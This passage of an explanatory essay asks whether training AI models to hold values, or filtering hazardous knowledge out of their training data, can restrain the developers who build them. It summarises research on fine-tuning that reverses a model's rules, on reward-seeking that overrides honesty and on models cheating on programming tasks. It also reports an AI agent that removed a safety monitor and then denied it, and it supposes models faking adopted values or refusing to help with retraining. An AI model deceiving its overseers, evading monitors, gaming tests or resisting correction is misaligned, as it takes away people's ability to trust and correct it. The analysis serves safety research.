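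*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers some evidence that this happens. Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version either that its grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, or the reverse. Then they measured how often it broke an explicit promise to be honest to finish a programming task. The late version did so 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point.

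A developer could easily override honesty of this kind by changing what the model believes about the reward. *Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis, based on a simple mathematical model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, practising a value across many tasks could strengthen reward-seeking instead of the value.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

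Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested reversal more directly. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, a constitution with five rules. Three were ordinary rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, to favour America and to prefer certain cheeses, were included because the original model had neither preference, so it was easy to see whether training had worked. The model learned the constitution from synthetic documents, then from example answers, and then from 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether its answers followed the rules.

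The team then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests written in one style. Without character training, the model's rate of harmful answers to new requests in that style rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 steps. The models with character training had reached 60 percent by then, but after 120 steps the two rates were about the same. When the team continued to reward answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, the character-trained models still reached 65 percent.

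Character training delayed the reversal but did not prevent it. Measurements at 60 and 120 steps can't establish exactly how long the delay was, but they show that it was short. A delay could still be useful if it gave employees time to notice what was happening and object, but a few dozen extra steps on a model of this size would hardly do that.

The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused even this delay, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much. Character training may have made harmful answers to such requests rarer to begin with, and in the simple model of reinforcement learning, rarer behaviour takes longer to reinforce. Or any extra training may slow later change, the same alternative that Jagadeesh and colleagues could not rule out.

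Giving reasons for the rules made little difference either. One version of the constitution listed the rules without explanation, another required the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other four from the rule about favouring America. All three led to similar rates of harmful answers. This is some evidence against the idea that a value lasts longer if the model can derive it from something deeper. However, loyalty to a country is an odd basis for honesty, and a more natural justification might work better.

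The character-trained models retained knowledge of their rules after losing the disposition to follow them, as did the trading clerks in the midtraining experiments. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model, they first reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because the object in question was "just a small weapon". Reminding the character-trained models of the constitution did not bring their harmful answers close to the starting level.

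The team also rewarded cheating on programming tasks. On one set of new tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. But on short writing tasks unlike the training, they cheated only about half as often as the original model. The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of opposing training. After the training on harmful answers, lying rose less in the character-trained models. The preference for America often faded, even when the later training didn't oppose it. As in OpenAI's experiment, traits tended to last in situations the new rewards didn't cover, but not reliably.

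This was a small test of whether long practice can entrench a value. The reinforcement learning on the constitution lasted only 60 steps, and the results for harmful answers include models that did not go through that stage. Each constitution had one character-training run, and all the training used LoRA. The opposing reward was unusually direct, with half of each batch written in the style that earned a reward for harmful answers. A value that a leading company reinforced over a much longer run might take longer to reverse, but no experiment has shown this.

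### Training for stability

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for how it behaves now. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead reward it for how it would behave after further training. Their method looks for the model π with the highest value of

min E_Q[r], taken over all models Q close to π

where E_Q[r] is the average reward that Q earns, and closeness depends on how much the two models' predictions differ. In practice, this comes to roughly

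E[r] − Var(r) / 2λ

where Var(r) is how much the reward varies from one answer to the next, and a smaller λ puts more weight on consistency. A model that is nearly always safe but occasionally gives a terrible answer scores worse than one that is more evenly safe, because further training could make the rare answers common.

The team trained two models of about seven billion weights this way on 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They trained others on the same data with a standard method. All were similarly safe at first. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or school maths, the models trained for stability kept more of their refusals than the others and did about as well on general tests. The method also helped preserve maths ability. After fine-tuning on programming, a maths model trained the standard way fell from 73 to 42 percent on a maths exam, while one trained for stability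 fell to 64.5 percent.

Since the starting model and data were the same, this is better evidence than the OpenAI comparison that reinforcement learning can make a disposition last longer. But none of the later training was meant to remove the refusals. A developer who wanted to remove them could train on harmful answers until the model had moved well outside the range the method was designed for.

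### What else breaks when a value goes

In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, models learned to break a rule with little damage to their other abilities. Rewarding harmful answers slightly lowered scores for following instructions, and rewarding cheating slightly lowered scores on difficult science questions.

Removing refusals seems to disturb other dispositions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that editing refusals out of two open models made them more optimistic about share prices and changed their stated confidence, but left their ability to follow instructions largely intact. When OpenAI rewarded versions of o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow subject, bad behaviour spread most strongly in one that had never learned to refuse.

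Companies face this problem when they make helpful-only models. Khursheed and colleagues report that in earlier work, simply training a model not to refuse led to an incoherent character and some emergent misalignment, and that character training helped with both. A developer who removes one value may therefore have to rebuild the rest of the character too. This takes real work, but the methods that instilled the first character can probably instill a second one.

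Researchers have also deliberately tried to tie safety to ability. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes training a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful data badly damages its general performance, and *SDD* (2025) has the same aim. This could deter an outsider who has only the finished weights, but the developer can keep a copy from before this training and fine-tune that instead.

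Saved copies make it easier to reverse any value that a model acquires late in training. Even if reinforcement learning had deeply ingrained honesty in a model, the company could return to the version saved before that stage and repeat the training with different rewards. In the OpenAI experiment, this would mean replacing 5 percent of the data. The model trained without the traits scored 5 points lower on difficult science questions and 7 points lower on a programming test, so leaving them out might weaken performance, although those traits included careful reasoning as well as good conduct. Repeating the whole stage could be expensive for a company that spends heavily on reinforcement learning, but it would already have the tasks, software and staff.

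## Whether missing skills could limit what a developer can order

A developer who wants a model's help with something terrible needs the model to be both willing and able. Making it willing has often taken only a few hundred training examples. Some people would therefore leave out a skill that the task requires, so that the model couldn't help however much the developer changed its values.

A single missing skill could limit what a developer can order if the plan can't succeed without it, nobody can easily supply it from elsewhere, and the developer can keep it out of the model without ruining the model for ordinary users. Some kinds of wrongdoing come close to meeting these conditions, but the kinds that matter most for restraining a developer don't.

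### Which skills a developer can remove

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Their own filter depended on that precision, because it identified sensitive documents by a list of terms, including "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that laboratories use as a marker, and "Newcastle disease virus". To answer one exam question, a model must identify which of several modified viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The answer comes from experiments, so a model that has read nothing about them can't easily work it out.

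The removed text should also contain little else that is useful for the model to learn, because the model loses that too. The table shows how these conditions apply to three kinds of wrongdoing.

| Task | What it needs | Where a model learns it | What else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a virus more dangerous | Results of particular experiments | A small set of specialist papers | Vaccine and virus research |
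| Watching a whole population | Programming, translating, matching records, summarising | Throughout the training text | Most office and software work |
| Seizing power | Planning, programming, persuading, drafting orders | Throughout the training text | Most of what people use assistants for |

The virus example fits best, though not perfectly. O'Brien and colleagues note that any real boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour tends to leave grey areas, because the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. They avoided this problem by using an existing exam as their target, but a company with customers in medicine couldn't avoid it.

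Even here, a developer could get around the gap without any retraining, by connecting the filtered model to a library of the removed text.

### Surveillance and seizing power

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists both biological weapons and mass surveillance among forbidden uses. Filtering could help with biological weapons but would do very little about mass surveillance.

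A government that wanted a file on every citizen's political views would need an AI system that could transcribe and translate phone calls, work out which numbers and accounts belong to the same person, summarise each person's messages, and sort people into groups. A hospital needs the same matching skill to merge two sets of patient records, and a company needs the same summarising and sorting skills to read thousands of customer complaints. Access to the records and enough processors to run many copies of the model make the surveillance possible on a large scale.

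A list of suspicious terms wouldn't help much, because words such as "message", "address" and "database" appear in all kinds of harmless text. The developer could still delete histories of secret police forces and manuals for surveillance equipment from the training data. But the model would keep nearly all the skills it needed to spy on people, and it might get worse at recognising an order to do so.

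Seizing power is even harder to prevent by removing skills. The special forces in Moscow in 1991 presumably knew how to storm a building, but the plotters lacked their cooperation. An AI system in a similar position might have to change who can log in to a ministry's network, draft an emergency decree, arrange transport, and write to officials who haven't chosen a side. IT staff, lawyers, logistics planners and political campaigners do this kind of work every day, so a company that removed these skills would have little left to sell.

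A coup depends on some precise facts, such as who commands a particular unit or how a ministry approves its orders. But the plotters probably know these and can put them in the prompt. A model that can read, plan and write software can also fill many smaller gaps by itself.

Narrower systems are a more promising version of the idea. A model that checks tax returns doesn't need to be able to write speeches or plan troop movements. If a government used a separate, limited model for each job, an official who wanted to misuse them would have fewer capabilities to misuse. This would limit the government more than the developer, though, because a developer that also had a general model could use that instead.

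### Who does the restoring

How hard it is to restore a missing skill depends heavily on who is trying. An outsider with a copy of the weights has to find or write the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the text their filter had removed.

The developer already has the text that was filtered out. The strong filter removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents, over a thousand times as many as the fine-tuning attack used. Many of them were harmless, but a developer could use a classifier to pick out the relevant ones. The developer also has the original training code, people who know how to run it, and tests for whether the skill has returned.

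Deleting the removed text wouldn't make much difference, because the company could collect it again and rerun the filter, which took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 processors. An outsider might manage something similar in this case, because the team used public training data and released its filtering code. It would be harder for outsiders if the company trained on private or licensed text.

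The developer might not need to train anything, since it may have kept an unfiltered version of the model for research or trusted customers. Gradient masking confines knowledge of a subject to certain weights, which the developer then deletes. If the developer saved a copy of those weights, it could restore the knowledge at once. These methods can still protect the public from people who download a model, but they do much less to restrain the company that built it.

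### The range of costs for one model

The experiments on models with 6.9 billion weights give a rough range for the compute needed to restore a missing skill. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for 34 GPU-hours without restoring the missing biology knowledge, so restoring it probably takes more. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that one complete training run at this size takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. That is an upper bound, because a developer could use that much compute to train an unrestricted model from scratch on the unfiltered text.

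The compute needed to train the filtered model on everything the filter removed falls between the two. If the removed documents were of average length, they came to about 47 billion tokens, or 8.5 percent of the text in a full run. One pass through them would take about 1,700 GPU-hours.

| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.75 an hour | Share of a full run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the biology papers | 34 | $60 | 0.17% | Did not restore the knowledge |
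| One pass through all the removed text | About 1,700 | About $3,000 | 8.5% | Unknown |
| A new run on unfiltered text | About 20,000 | $35,000 | 100% | The unrestricted model |

The middle row is only an estimate. The unfiltered model also read this text just once, but alongside everything else, and a finished model might learn from it differently. Developers might have to mix in other text to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew, but they could use less compute by leaving out the harmless documents. In the protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, training on the removed sequences fully restored the models.

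The upper bound is nearly 600 times the cost of the failed attack, so the true cost is very uncertain. But the developer could afford even the upper bound, since it has already paid for one such run. O'Brien and colleagues did all the pretraining for their several models under a $476,000 computing contract. An outsider with the money and text for a complete run would have little reason to start with somebody else's filtered model.

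Restoring missing skills would take more compute in a larger model, but it isn't clear how much more. If a leading model took three months to pretrain and the shares in the table stayed the same, one pass through the removed text would take about eight days on the same processors. Studies that measured how this share changes with model size found opposite trends, so the eight-day estimate could be much too high or too low.

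### What a modest cost could still do

A safeguard can be useful even if undoing it costs little. One person can type an order to a model in a minute, perhaps in anger or without telling anyone. Retraining the model means choosing data, reserving processors, checking the results and deploying the new version. These steps take time, leave records and usually involve other people, who can ask what the work is for.

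OpenAI's Model Spec already has a rule that could force this kind of deliberate act. Its highest level of instructions, called root, consists mostly of prohibitions. Only OpenAI can send the model system messages, which rank above customers' instructions, but even these can't override a root-level rule. On paper, then, an OpenAI manager couldn't simply order the model to break such a rule. The company would have to change the Spec or the model. Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the October 2026 revision kept this arrangement.

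In practice the protection is weaker. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A company that already had a version without the usual refusals could also use it and avoid the retraining.

Restoring missing knowledge would probably be easier to notice than changing a value. Baines and colleagues used 164 examples to turn their trading clerks away from the charter, and an engineer could slip that many into a routine training run. Billions of tokens of virology would be harder to hide, although a company could describe them as preparation for vaccine research.

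This advantage applies mainly to narrow technical hazards. A useful general model already has the skills for mass surveillance or a seizure of power, so the company would only have to change the model's values, and the delay would last only as long as that retraining. The delay would also do less good if AI systems did most of the training, because fewer employees would see what was happening.

### When durable values prevent correction

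If values were very hard to reverse, a developer would also struggle to correct its own mistakes. Constantin reports that a week before the new Model Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A company that finds behaviour like this needs to be able to train it out.

People also disagree about which values are mistakes. The October revision removed the sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described such changes as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks the company should have given both values more weight. If removing those values had been as hard as supplying missing knowledge, OpenAI couldn't easily have made this change in its existing models. Whether that would have been good depends on who is right about the values.

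Where filtering out knowledge works, it can limit a model without making its other behaviour harder to correct. A developer that had filtered out too much could put it back, and a lack of virology knowledge would not itself make a model resist learning virology.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude tries to avoid the conflict by separating two kinds of refusal. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude should act as a conscientious objector and refuse harmful requests, even from Anthropic. But the constitution puts safety first, which here means that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, for instance by secretly doing a task badly.

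OpenAI puts more emphasis on following people's instructions. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The company wants them to follow a chain of command, even when some people would object to the result in a particular case. It argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions deserve obedience, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

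The October revision gives models more room for judgement but keeps this limit. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes models that can handle situations their instructions don't cover while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz describes a new section under which the model should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and tell people when it disagrees with a decision. The model can point out consequences people may have missed but shouldn't replace their decision with its own, and this also applies to OpenAI's own instructions.

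Both companies want their models to keep some limits even when ordered to break them, and both want to keep the power to retrain those models. Neither seems to want to give its models a value it couldn't remove. A value as hard to reverse as missing knowledge is to supply might restrain a developer better than either company's approach, but it would also conflict with what both say about correction.

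Even an honest refusal to help with retraining could make correction difficult, because somebody else must then be able to do the work. If AI systems come to run most of a company's training, people may need the systems' active help just to remain able to train models on their own.

One researcher in the online debate about such refusals described further obstacles. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour the model never tries, and developers who trained on written examples instead might depend on the same model to write them. The model might also pretend to have adopted the new values, or argue openly and honestly against the change and persuade the people in charge to drop it.

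The same researcher preferred to keep a second group of AI models that almost never refuse, with separate classifiers to guard against misuse. These models could retrain the main ones if people decided that the main ones had the wrong values. This would make correction easier, but it would also give the developer obedient models that probably had all the skills needed to seize power. The developer would also control the classifiers. Anyone who took charge of the second group could use it to carry out a wrongful order directly, or to remove the values that made the main models refuse.
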